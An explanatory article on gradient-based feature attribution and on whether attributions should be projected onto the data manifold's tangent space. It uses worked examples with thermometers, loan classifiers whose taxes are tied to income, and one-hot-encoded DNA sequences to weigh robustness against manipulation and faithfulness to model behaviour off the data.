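# Off-manifold explanations: should feature attributions lie in the tangent space of the data manifold?

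## Attribution vectors, the data manifold, and tangent and normal components

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (such as a pixel, an applicant's income, or a letter of DNA) a score for its part in the output. Together, these scores form the attribution vector. A doctor can use this vector to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis, and a bank can use it to give an applicant reasons for a refusal. Both uses assume that the vector is faithful, meaning that it correctly reflects what the model responds to.

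Real data occupy very little of a model's input space. A 32-by-32 greyscale image is a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, and nearly all points in that space look like television static. Researchers commonly assume that realistic images lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Under this assumption, a few directions from any image lead to other realistic images, and many more lead off the surface. Attribution vectors usually have components in both kinds of direction. Some researchers propose removing or preventing the off-surface component because the training data do not determine how a model behaves there. Others reply that the model still behaves in some way off the surface, and that an explanation of the model should show this behaviour.

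### Four attribution methods

Write f(x) for the score that a model gives to one class, x = (x₁, …, x_d) for the input, and ∇f(x) for the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of f with respect to each feature. The simplest attribution vector is the gradient itself:

Gradient: ∇f(x)

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated using the gradient as an attribution with a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of the weight wᵢ shows how much pixel i matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are given by the gradient. A large gradient entry means that a small change to that pixel changes the network's score a lot.

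Input × Gradient multiplies each entry by the value of the feature (⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication):

Input × Gradient: x ⊙ ∇f(x)

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets Input × Gradient as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how this differs from the plain gradient with a linear model that predicts future capital from two investments as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), whatever the sums invested. For someone who puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, Input × Gradient is (1,050, 100), which reverses the order of importance. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution because it concerns tiny changes around the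 input, and the product a global one because it concerns a feature's whole effect compared with a reference value.

SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad: (1/n) Σⱼ ∇f(x + εⱼ), with each εⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues averaged gradients because they had observed that the partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuate sharply along a line of images so short that its two ends look identical to a person. In their experiments, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference.

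Integrated Gradients averages as well, but along a straight line from a baseline x′, a reference input such as an all-black image:

Integrated Gradients, entry i: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients for functions that flatten out. Their example is the one-feature function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, but it is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at the input is 0 and the feature appears to have no effect. The average gradient along the path is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. In general, the entries of Integrated Gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property they call completeness.

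### Tangent and normal components

A k-dimensional manifold M in d-dimensional space is a set that resembles ordinary k-dimensional space when you zoom in far enough, as the Earth's surface looks flat from the ground. The tangent space at a point x is the k-dimensional space formed by the velocities at x of all smooth curves that run within M through x. It contains the directions in which a data point at x can move slightly and stay on the manifold, to first order. The normal space at x contains the directions at right angles to every tangent direction and has d − k dimensions.

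Any vector v splits in exactly one way into a tangential and a normal component. If τ₁, …, τ_k are perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space, the tangential component is

Pv = (v·τ₁)τ₁ + … + (v·τ_k)τ_k

and the normal component is the rest, v − Pv. The matrix P is the orthogonal projection onto the tangent space.

Suppose two thermometers hang in the same oven and always agree. Every recorded pair of readings (x₁, x₂) lies on the line x₂ = x₁, a one-dimensional manifold in the plane with tangent direction τ = (1, 1)/√2. Let the model be f = x₁, which depends only on the first thermometer. Its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. Since (1, 0)·τ = 1/√2, the gradient's tangential component is (0.5, 0.5) and its normal component is (0.5, −0.5).

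The model g = x₂ has the gradient (0, 1), which splits into a tangential component (0.5, 0.5) and a normal component (−0.5, 0.5). The model 11x₁ − 10x₂ has the gradient (11, −10), which splits into (0.5, 0.5) and (10.5, −10.5). All three models give the same output for every pair of readings on the line. Their gradients have the same tangential component and differ only in the normal component.

The same holds on curved manifolds. Let f and g be any two differentiable models that agree on M, and let a curve in M pass through x with velocity v. By the chain rule the output of f changes along the curve at the rate ∇f(x)·v, and the output of g at the rate ∇g(x)·v. The outputs are equal all along the curve, so the rates are equal too, and this is true for every tangent v. The difference ∇f(x) − ∇g(x) is therefore at right angles to the whole tangent space, and projection removes it:

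P∇f(x) = P∇g(x)

This shared vector is the gradient of the model restricted to the manifold. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) based their argument for projection on this equality. They also proved that, for any smooth model, one can construct another smooth model with the same values on the manifold and an almost arbitrary normal gradient there. The normal component therefore provides no information about the model's outputs on real data.

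On the manifold, the projected gradient P∇f(x) is the gradient of a different model, f(Π(x)), where Π moves any input near the manifold to the closest point on it. The output of f(Π(x)) is constant along the normal directions, and *The Manifold-Index Model* (2026) shows, in a study of regression on manifolds, that such a function has no normal gradient. In the oven example, f(Π(x)) is the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, so (0.5, 0.5) is a correct gradient for a model that averages the thermometers, whereas f uses only one.

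The equality holds for projected gradients but does not automatically hold for other projected attribution vectors. Suppose the second thermometer's scale has numbers twice as large, so the data lie on x₂ = 2x₁. The models x₁ and x₂/2 agree on all data. At the point (1, 2), Input × Gradient gives (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. Projecting these vectors onto the line gives (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), so the explanations still disagree. Anders and colleagues avoid this by projecting only the gradient factor. The resulting attribution, x ⊙ P∇f(x), is (0.2, 0.8) for both models, but it does not lie in the tangent space. For Integrated Gradients, they project each gradient along the path with the matrix P for the input x, because the intermediate points may not lie on the manifold. They obtain exact agreement in the flat case, provided that the manifold contains the baseline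 and every intermediate point.

### Estimating the tangent space

The manifold of real data is unknown, so P has to be estimated from samples. Anders and colleagues used two procedures. In the first, the hyperplane method, they found the nearest neighbours of x in the training set and fitted the k-dimensional plane that passes closest to them and to x. Perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, q_k in that plane give P = q₁q₁ᵀ + … + q_kq_kᵀ. For small images of handwritten digits and of clothing, they chose a plane of 30 dimensions, which was enough to reconstruct the images well. The method needs neighbours that are slight variations of x. In CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the nearest neighbours by pixel distance are too different from x, so the plane through them is a poor approximation of the tangent space.

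For CIFAR10 they turned to an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each image to a short code z and a decoder D rebuilds the image from the code. If the decoder produces only realistic images, a small change δ in the code moves the output along the manifold:

D(z + δ) ≈ D(z) + Jδ

where J is the Jacobian of the decoder, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The columns of J are therefore tangent vectors. One can approximate them by nudging one code entry at a time and subtracting the two outputs, the route taken in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024). Anders and colleagues computed J itself and applied a singular value decomposition, J = UΣV. The columns of U, the left singular vectors, are perpendicular directions in image space, and the singular values in Σ measure how far the image moves along each of them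 for a unit step in the code. The k columns with the largest singular values span the estimated tangent space. On CIFAR10 the computation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

The theory behind this is exact only for an autoencoder with no reconstruction error. For an ordinary well-trained one, Anders and colleagues call the result a reasonable expectation that they have not proved. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026), a paper on steering image generators, treats an exact manifold as an idealisation. When data only concentrate near a low-dimensional structure, the singular values in the off-manifold directions of its generator are small but not zero. In that case, k is a threshold that the researcher sets. Real variation that the autoencoder reproduces poorly can fall outside this cutoff, and projection will then delete it along with the noise.

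### The tangential fraction

With an estimate of P one can measure how much of an attribution vector E lies along the manifold. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, use the ratio of lengths

tangential fraction = ‖PE‖ / ‖E‖

which is 1 for a tangent vector and 0 for a normal one. For f = x₁ in the oven it is 1/√2, about 0.71. Their hypothesis was that attributions are more structured and explanatory the larger this fraction is; the 2023 version by Bordt and colleagues replaces "structured and explanatory" with "perceptually-aligned", a narrower claim about how attributions look to people.

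A random vector also has some length in the tangent space, so a measured fraction should be compared with the fraction expected by chance. If a vector's d entries are independent standard normal variables, its direction is uniformly random, and we can rotate the axes so that the first k of them span the tangent space. The squared fraction is then the sum of the first k squared entries divided by the sum of all d. Each squared entry averages 1/d of the total, so the squared fraction averages exactly k/d, and the fraction itself is about √(k/d). For k = 10 and d = 1,024, that is 0.099. (The true mean is slightly lower, about 0.096, because the average of a square root is below the square root of the average.) The standard deviation across random vectors is roughly 0.02. The average of 0.31 that Bordt and colleagues report for the raw gradient of a digit classifier is thus far above chance,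 though most of the gradient's length is still in the normal space.

Some published comparisons mix the two scales. *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations* (Simpson, Costanza and colleagues, 2025) defines its measure as the squared fraction but sets the random level at √(k/d) instead of k/d. On CIFAR10, with k = 144 and d = 3,072, the plot therefore shows the random level at 0.22, but a random vector would score 0.047. An attribution with a squared fraction of 0.1 looks worse than random on that plot, although it is about twice the correct random level.

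A high fraction does not make an attribution correct. A vector picked at random from the tangent space has a fraction of 1 but is unrelated to the model, and Bordt and colleagues accept that tangent vectors are always structured but need not explain anything. A low fraction can also be misleading. The gradient of the model 11x₁ − 10x₂ has a fraction of only 0.05, yet its projection onto the tangent space is the same as that of f's gradient.

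### Tangent vectors, realistic queries and insensitive models

People who want explanations to respect the data manifold may want any of three properties, each of which can hold when another fails. The attribution vector could be tangent to the manifold at the input, the method could evaluate the model's output or gradient only at realistic inputs, or the model's output could barely change when an input leaves the manifold.

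An attribution method can query the model only on realistic inputs and still produce a vector outside the tangent space. For example, suppose Integrated Gradients is applied to f = x₁ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2). Every point on the path is a pair of matching readings, so every input is realistic, but the attribution is (2, 0), and its normal component is (1, −1). *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) replaces the straight line between images with a curve that follows a manifold learned by an autoencoder, but Simpson and colleagues point out that this still does not place the attribution in the tangent space. There is also no special reason to treat the straight line as neutral. Several proofs derive it from sets of axioms, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

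A method can also query the model off the manifold and still return a tangent attribution. SmoothGrad's queries are almost entirely off the manifold, because random noise in 1,024 dimensions has only about a tenth of its length along a 10-dimensional tangent space. For the averaging model (x₁ + x₂)/2, it returns (0.5, 0.5), which is a tangent vector.

Insensitivity off the manifold is a property of the model, and one obtains it by training a different model. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, define it by adding small random noise u to an input and comparing the mean squared change in output from the normal part of the noise with the change from all of it. For small noise f(x + u) − f(x) is close to ∇f(x)·u, and the ratio of the two changes tends to

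‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖²

which is 1 minus the squared tangential fraction of the gradient. In this limit a model is insensitive off the manifold exactly when its gradient is tangent, and the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues states that equivalence. For larger noise it depends on how strongly the manifold curves, since a long step in a normal direction may land on another part of it. The theorem also concerns the raw gradient alone. With data on x₂ = 2x₁, the model (x₁ + 2x₂)/5 has a tangent gradient, (0.2, 0.4), but its Input × Gradient vector at (1, 2) is (0.2, 0.8), which is not tangent.

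Projecting a gradient onto the tangent space does not change the model. After projection, the model 11x₁ − 10x₂ has the same harmless-looking explanation as the average of the two thermometer readings, but its output still changes by 10 degrees when the second thermometer is off by one degree.

### Two senses of reliance

Whether that swing belongs in an explanation depends on what it means for a model to rely on a feature. It could mean that the output changes when the input varies as real data do, or that the output changes when the input moves in some direction, whether or not real data vary that way. In the second sense, f = x₁ relies only on the first thermometer. In the first sense, the two readings cannot be told apart because they always move together, so (0.5, 0.5) splits the credit equally.

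Two of the conditions that researchers place on attributions conflict. Sundararajan and colleagues require a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend mathematically. The projected gradient of f breaks this rule, because it gives 0.5 to a thermometer that f does not depend on. The argument for projection relies on a different condition, that all models that agree on the data get equal attributions. In the oven example, only the zero vector, which explains nothing, satisfies both conditions. The functions f = x₁ and g = x₂ would have to share one vector, whose second entry is zero because f does not depend on x₂ and whose first entry is zero because g does not depend on x₁. Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the conflict by requiring equal attributions only for networks with equal outputs on all inputs, realistic or not.

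Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the scattered specks in an image's gradient map are meaningless local fluctuations or mark pixels that are central to the network's decision. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) partly support the second reading in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that networks built from the common ReLU unit sometimes do rely on individual pixels, and that methods that smooth the specks away explain a surrogate model, which makes the explanations less faithful to the original network. Srinivas and colleagues, however, observe that even the best possible classifier is undefined off the manifold, because no class has any data there. A trained network's behaviour in that region is real, but the data did not require it.

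The distinction matters in practice once inputs can leave the manifold. If the first thermometer breaks, f fails but g still works, so an engineer deciding which thermometer to service needs the full gradient (1, 0). A cook who wants to know how the output responds to a hotter oven can use either gradient, because (1, 0) and the projected gradient (0.5, 0.5) both give a one-degree change when both readings rise by one degree.

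## Two loan classifiers that agree on every applicant but have different gradients

Anders and colleagues, who introduced projection under the name "tangent-space-projected explanations", considered a bank that gives applicants feature attributions to show that it did not refuse them because of their gender. They argued that such attributions prove little. Training determines how a classifier's output changes along the data manifold, but most of an attribution vector usually lies in directions that training does not constrain. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every applicant and still have gradients that give the most weight to different features.

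### What training leaves open

The argument is based on an extension theorem. Take a smooth, closed k-dimensional manifold M in d-dimensional input space, a smooth function f that has values only on M, and a normal vector v(x) that varies smoothly with x in M. Then there is a smooth function F on the whole input space with

F(x) = f(x) and ∇F(x) = ∇_M f(x) + v(x) for every x in M

where ∇_M f is the gradient of f within the manifold. The values of f fix the tangential component of the gradient, and the normal component can be anything.

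If M is flat, one can write F down directly:

F(x) = f(Π(x)) + v(Π(x))·(x − Π(x))

where Π(x) is again the point of M closest to x. On M, x equals Π(x), so the last term is zero and F agrees with f. A step off M in a normal direction changes the last term at a rate that v sets. In the oven example, let f be the average of the two readings and v = (10.5, −10.5). The formula then gives 11x₁ − 10x₂.

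On a curved manifold, Anders and colleagues build a function of this kind in each small patch, using coordinates that flatten M, and blend these functions with smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere. Each function equals f on M, so the blend does too. The gradients of the weights add up to zero, so blending does not change the chosen gradient. They could not find the theorem in the literature but suspected it would be obvious to differential geometers.

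Training, validation and test losses depend only on outputs at data points, so if the data lie on M, every choice of v gives the same losses. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses "underspecification" for the general case where models perform alike on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere, and argues that such cases call for additional knowledge about the task.

Training still leaves the weights with some normal component. In logistic regression, the linear classifier used in the loan example below, each training example moves the weights by a multiple of its own input vector. If all the inputs lie in a plane through the origin, these updates leave the normal component at its initial value, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. This fits Anders and colleagues' description of the normal component as essentially random.

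A second theorem bounds how closely the gradient can be made to match an arbitrary target. If one rescales the gradient and the target so that no entry of either exceeds 0.5 in size, some model with the same outputs on the data has a gradient whose mean squared distance from the target is at most k/d, which Anders and colleagues write as d/D. They prove this by choosing v to match the target exactly in the d − k normal directions. In each of the k tangential directions the squared difference is at most 1, so averaging over all d directions gives k/d. For a 30-dimensional manifold of images with 784 pixels, the bound is 0.038, compared with a largest possible distance of 1.

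This proof measures entries along axes that run along and across the manifold, so the limit of 0.5 has to hold on those axes, not just pixel by pixel. For example, the average of the two thermometers has the gradient (0.5, 0.5). If the target is (−0.5, −0.5), the difference is (1, 1), which is entirely tangential, so no choice of v reduces it. The mean squared distance stays at 1, although k/d is only 1/2. In general, the smallest achievable mean squared distance to a target h is ‖P(∇f − h)‖²/d. It is small when the difference between gradient and target has little to do with how the data vary, as one would expect for most arbitrary targets, but a target that resembles real variation is harder to match.

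### The loan classifiers

In the loan example, a bank scores each applicant on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and on income, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts it into a probability of approval. Men score between 0.9 and 1, and women between −0.9 and −0.8, so with a cut-off at 50 per cent the bank lends to all men and no women. Anders and colleagues used synthetic applicants because the licences of the two real credit datasets they tried first did not allow publication.

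The bank now adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. Under a flat tax of 40 per cent, taxes = 0.4 × income, so every applicant satisfies

n·x = 0, with n = (0, 0.4, −1)

and n is normal to the plane that contains the data. Let classifier A have the weights (0.9, 0.1, 0), so that it ignores taxes. Adding 10n gives classifier B, with the weights (0.9, 4.1, −10). (Anders and colleagues added 1,000n, which makes the same point with larger numbers.) A woman with income 0.5 and taxes 0.2 scores −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85 under A and −0.9 + 2.05 − 2 = −0.85 under B. The scores agree in the same way for every applicant who obeys the tax rule.

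Projecting a weight vector w onto the plane subtracts (w·n / n·n) n from it, where n·n = 1.16. This subtracts 0.034n from A's weight vector and 10.034n from B's, and the two results are equal.

| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Gender's share of total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Gradient of B | 0.9 | 4.1 | −10 | 6% |
| Projected gradient of A or B | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 | 88% |

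Someone who reads B's full gradient would conclude that money matters far more than gender, although B's decisions about real applicants follow gender exactly. The projected gradient corrects this. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) defend the same position as a general principle: explanations should not depend on what a model does off the manifold. Their test of an explanation, AXE, tries to predict the model's decision for a data point from its decisions for the nearest points, comparing points only on the features that the explanation ranks highest. B's full gradient ranks taxes first, and taxes are unrelated to gender in the synthetic data, so the prediction would be right about half the time. The projected gradient ranks gender first, so the prediction would always be right.

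However, the correction depends on treating the whole plane as the manifold. Gender takes only two values, so the applicants occupy two separate line segments, one for men and one for women. Gender is constant along each segment, so strictly the only tangent direction is (0, 1, 0.4). Projecting onto it gives (0, 0.086, 0.034), which removes gender from the explanation of a classifier that decides by gender. Estimating the tangent space from nearest neighbours would have the same problem, because a man and a woman are always at least 2 apart, while two applicants of the same gender are at most about 1.08 apart.

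Comparing outputs directly avoids the problem. Changing gender while holding income and taxes fixed changes the score by 1.8 under both classifiers, and both inputs are realistic. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) recommends repeatedly querying the model in this way, since an attribution of zero does not necessarily mean that the output is insensitive to the feature.

### Projected explanations of image classifiers

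Anders and colleagues found that unprojected explanations of image classifiers could also be manipulated. The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still counts this weakness of after-the-fact explanations among the field's most significant findings. Anders and colleagues also compared the projected explanations of the original and altered networks. They projected onto the 30-dimensional planes for MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and used a separate autoencoder for each of the ten classes of CIFAR10.

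The projected maps of the two networks looked much alike and were also similar by numerical measures. They had fewer scattered specks than the unprojected maps. Anders and colleagues had much less success when they tried to manipulate the projected maps directly. Some difference between the two networks' maps was to be expected, because the tangent spaces were estimates and the networks did not agree exactly. The original CIFAR10 network classified 92.5 per cent of test images correctly, and the altered ones between 91.5 and 92.1 per cent.

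Some of the resemblance may come from the subspace itself. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, all projected gradients for a given image are combinations of the same 30 patterns, so even two unrelated networks would produce somewhat similar maps. Comparing the projected maps of unrelated networks would show how large this effect is.

Anders and colleagues also tested the maps by pixel-flipping on FashionMNIST. They removed the pixels with the highest scores, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. Projected maps performed well, which suggests that they identify pixels that affect the network's output. But Anders and colleagues filled the gaps this way to limit erratic off-manifold behaviour, so the test is poorly suited to detecting anything important that projection removed.

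The separate autoencoders for CIFAR10 raise the same issue as gender in the loan data. An autoencoder trained only on cats learns how cats differ from each other. Its training doesn't require it to learn the directions that would make a cat more like a dog, but those directions may explain why the network classified an image as a cat.

Projection also guarantees equal explanations only for models with equal scores, and models with equal probabilities can have different scores. An image classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function q(x) to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇q to every score's gradient. Since ∇q can have a tangential component,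 two networks that assign the same probabilities to every image can have different projected gradients. If we explain the difference between two class scores instead, q cancels. The loan classifiers do not have this problem because each has a single score, which its probability determines.

Gradients can differ even more when models share only their final decisions. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that two classifiers can assign the same label to every possible input and still have unrelated gradients everywhere except near the decision boundary. They also found large disagreements between models that had not been manipulated. On German Credit, a credit-risk dataset, individual models with similar accuracy agreed on average on fewer than two of their five most important features. Projecting attributions onto the manifold's tangent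 space would remove any disagreement normal to the manifold, but the tangential parts may still disagree.

### An applicant who breaks the tax rule

Suppose a man applies with income 1 and taxes of 0.5 instead of 0.4. Classifier A ignores taxes, so his score is still 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and his probability of approval is 73 per cent. Classifier B gives him 0.9 + 4.1 − 5 = 0, a probability of 50 per cent, because the extra 0.1 in taxes lowers its score by 1.

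B's full gradient predicts this drop exactly, since −10 × 0.1 = −1. The projected gradient is the same for both classifiers and predicts a rise of 0.034 × 0.1, or about 0.003. For B, this prediction has the wrong sign and is nearly 300 times too small. A better estimate of the tangent space would not help, because the projection is already exact. The projected explanation keeps only what all models with the same scores on the data have in common, so it resists manipulation but also cannot show that these two models differ.

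This weakens the argument from underdetermination. The data do not determine the weight on taxes, but once the bank has chosen B, that weight is −10 and affects anyone whose taxes do not match their income. Rawal and colleagues also want explanations to reveal differences between models that make similar predictions. Their two principles are compatible when the models differ on the data, but A and B differ only off it.

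The right explanation for an applicant depends on which change he has in mind. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about a customer refused a phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that it may be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. If the applicant wants to know the effect of a pay rise of 0.1, which would also raise his taxes by 0.04, both full gradients and the projected one give the same answer, an increase of 0.01. If he thinks the bank has his taxes wrong and wants to know the effect of correcting them to 0.4, only B's full gradient gives the right answer under B, which is that his probability would go from 50 back to 73 per cent.

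### When the tax rule holds

The rule linking taxes to income is safest when the bank's own software calculates taxes from income. No applicant can then break it, just as no input can break certain constraints on DNA sequences. Together, the software and the classifier form a function of only gender and income. By the chain rule, the effect of income under B is 4.1 − 0.4 × 10 = 0.1, the same as under A. The bank could also leave taxes out. *Collinearity*, a review by Dormann, Elith and colleagues of linked inputs in ecological models, recommends dropping one input whenever two are exact linear functions of each other. Without taxes, the bank's model has no normal direction of this kind, and there is no need to decide how to split credit between income and taxes, which also depends on the units of each.

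If income and taxes come from separate documents, the rule holds only while the circumstances behind it stay the same. Dormann and colleagues conclude that a model with linked inputs predicts reliably within the range of its data as long as the link doesn't change. In their simulations, every method tested predicted worse when the link changed. They also found that links with a causal basis tend to be steadier. In their climate records, some correlations moved by 0.2 over decades or changed sign, but the correlation between temperature and the dryness of the air, which are causally linked, fluctuated by only about 0.1.

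Even a tax rule set by law can change. Estonia raised its flat income tax from 20 to 22 per cent on 1 January 2025, according to the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *Income and social taxes*. Suppose a bank had trained a classifier like B under the old rate, with 10 × (0, 0.2, −1) added to its weights. The score of every applicant whose records reflected the new rate would have fallen by 0.2 × income, although nobody had become a worse borrower, whereas a classifier like A would have kept the same scores.

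Even within a single year, the share of income that people in Estonia pay in tax depends on how much they earn. The Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *Income tax and basic exemption* gives an exemption of 700 euros a month for 2026. At the 22 per cent rate, income tax is 11 per cent of a monthly income of 1,400 euros and 20 per cent of a monthly income of 7,700 euros. On a graph of tax against income, the data follow a flat line up to 700 euros and a sloping line above it. The two lines have different tangent directions, and there is no tangent at the corner where they meet, so it would be wrong to use a single plane for all applicants.

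Errors in the data can break the rule for individual applicants. On the engineering blog of the bank Nubank, Almeida gives the example of a system that stores missing values as "null" during training but sends them as zero in live use. If an applicant with income 1 has no tax record and the system enters zero, B's score rises by 4, while A's stays the same.

Applicants can also break the rule on purpose. In *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion of 2002 to 2005*, Mian and Sufi compared growth in the incomes stated on American mortgage applications with growth in the incomes in tax records. Areas where stated incomes most outgrew those in tax records also had high mortgage fraud by independent measures. According to Chicago Booth's *How fraud fueled the housing boom and increased poverty*, the two growth rates were correlated from 1991 to 2007,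 except among loans outside the stricter government-backed standards between 2002 and 2005, where the correlation was zero.

A mismatch between income and taxes can therefore be a useful warning, and a lender would want to know how its model responds to one. B responds badly in the case of the woman with income 0.5 and taxes 0.2, whose score is −0.85. If she states an income of 0.8 and her tax record stays the same, B raises her score to 0.38 and approves the loan, while A raises it only to −0.82. The projected gradient predicts almost no change under either classifier.

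The bank could enforce the rule by holding back any application in which taxes differ from 0.4 × income by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the mismatch can move B's score by at most 0.1. Anders and colleagues used 1,000n in place of 10n. In their version, the same tolerance would allow a change of 10, and rounding taxes to three decimal places could move the score by 0.5. To choose a safe tolerance, the bank must know the size of the normal component, which the projected explanation leaves out.

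## DNA sequences and unit-length outputs, where the constraint is exact

The tax rule linked two facts about applicants, but one could change without the other. Other constraints come from how software encodes its inputs, so every input obeys them, even one unlike anything in the training data. The standard encoding of DNA imposes such a constraint.

### One-hot coding

A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, one for each kind of nucleotide. To feed it to a network, researchers give each position four inputs, one per letter, and set the input for the letter present to 1 and the other three to 0. In this one-hot coding, A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The four numbers at each position always sum to 1, so a sequence of 200 letters is a point in 800-dimensional space that satisfies 200 equations, one per position. All such sequences therefore lie in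 the same 600-dimensional plane.

Replacing an A with a C changes the four numbers by (−1, 1, 0, 0). The entries of any such change sum to zero, so it is a tangent direction of the plane, and combinations of these changes give all the tangent directions. The normal direction at each position is (1, 1, 1, 1), which raises all four inputs equally.

A network's response in the normal direction can be anything. A unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant. Adding 5 to all four weights at one position and subtracting 5 from the constant leaves the unit's value unchanged for every sequence, because exactly one of the four inputs at that position is 1. The network's predictions stay the same, but all four entries of its gradient at that position shift by the same amount.

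### Subtracting the mean gradient

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, proposed removing this arbitrary shift by projection. Let G be the four gradient entries at one position and μ their mean. The unit normal is n = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, so G·n is half the sum of the entries, or 2μ. The normal component is (G·n)n = (μ, μ, μ, μ), and subtracting it gives

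corrected entry for letter a: G_a − μ, with μ = (G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T)/4

For DNA, the angle α between the gradient G at a given position and the plane satisfies sin α = 2|μ|/‖G‖, and cos α is the tangential fraction at that position. For proteins, which have 20 letters, the mean μ is over 20 entries.

Suppose the gradient at a position is (0.9, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4) and the letter present is A. The mean is 0.6.

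| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Corrected gradient | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Predicted effect of replacing A, from either row | 0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The gradient has length 1.26, so sin α is 1.2/1.26 and the angle is about 73 degrees. Projection removes most of the gradient's length but doesn't change the predicted effect of any swap, because that effect depends only on the difference between two entries, and subtracting the mean from both leaves their difference unchanged.

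The correction changes the scores shown in attribution maps. Researchers often draw these maps with Input × Gradient, which keeps only the entry for the letter present. If that letter were C, the raw score of 0.5 would suggest that C raises the output, but the corrected score of −0.1 shows that C gives a slightly lower output than the average letter.

A gradient of (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) is even more misleading. Swapping the base at that position has no predicted effect, but the position's raw score is as high as that of the A in the table. Some recent work still uses raw gradients. *WTKO-CNN* (2026), a study of which stretches of DNA are accessible in normal and genetically altered cells, scores each position by its largest absolute gradient entry, which here is 0.9. *Large-scale data-driven pre-trained DNA models enhance performance across diverse genomics tasks* (2026) multiplies the gradient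 by the one-hot input, which also gives 0.9.

### Tests on synthetic and real sequences

Nobody knows exactly which letters matter in real DNA, so Majdandzic and colleagues built 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters and planted motifs in them, short patterns that proteins bind to. Sequences in the positive class had three to five motifs from a small set belonging to five proteins, and the other sequences had motifs from a much larger pool. They trained four convolutional networks to tell the classes apart, each from 50 random initialisations. They then compared the known motifs with attribution maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines (here ten shuffled copies of the sequence). The correction consistently improved the match on all three measures.

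One of those measures, cosine similarity, was bound to improve. Majdandzic and colleagues built the reference vector by subtracting 0.25 from the known probability of each letter, so the four entries at each position sum to zero and the vector is tangent to the plane. Removing an attribution's normal component shortens it without changing its dot product with a tangent vector, so any positive cosine rises, whatever the network has learned. The other two measure how well the scores of the letters in the sequence separate motif positions from the background. The correction could have made these worse, so their gains are better evidence that it helps.

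About 20 to 40 per cent of positions had gradients more than 30 degrees from the plane, 10 to 20 per cent were above 45 degrees, and 5 to 15 per cent were above 60. Random gradients would give similar shares. If the four entries were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the shares would be 39, 18 and 6 per cent. Majdandzic and colleagues noted that the angles mostly centred on zero and concluded that the learned functions largely align with the plane. But at most positions the networks' gradients were at best modestly closer to the plane than random ones, and at least about as many were nearly perpendicular to it.

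Larger random starting weights produced larger normal components. As with the loan classifiers, training leaves part of the normal component at its initial value. A first-layer unit has four weights at each position, and each step of plain gradient descent changes their sum by the same amount at every position. The differences between these sums therefore remain as they were at the random start.

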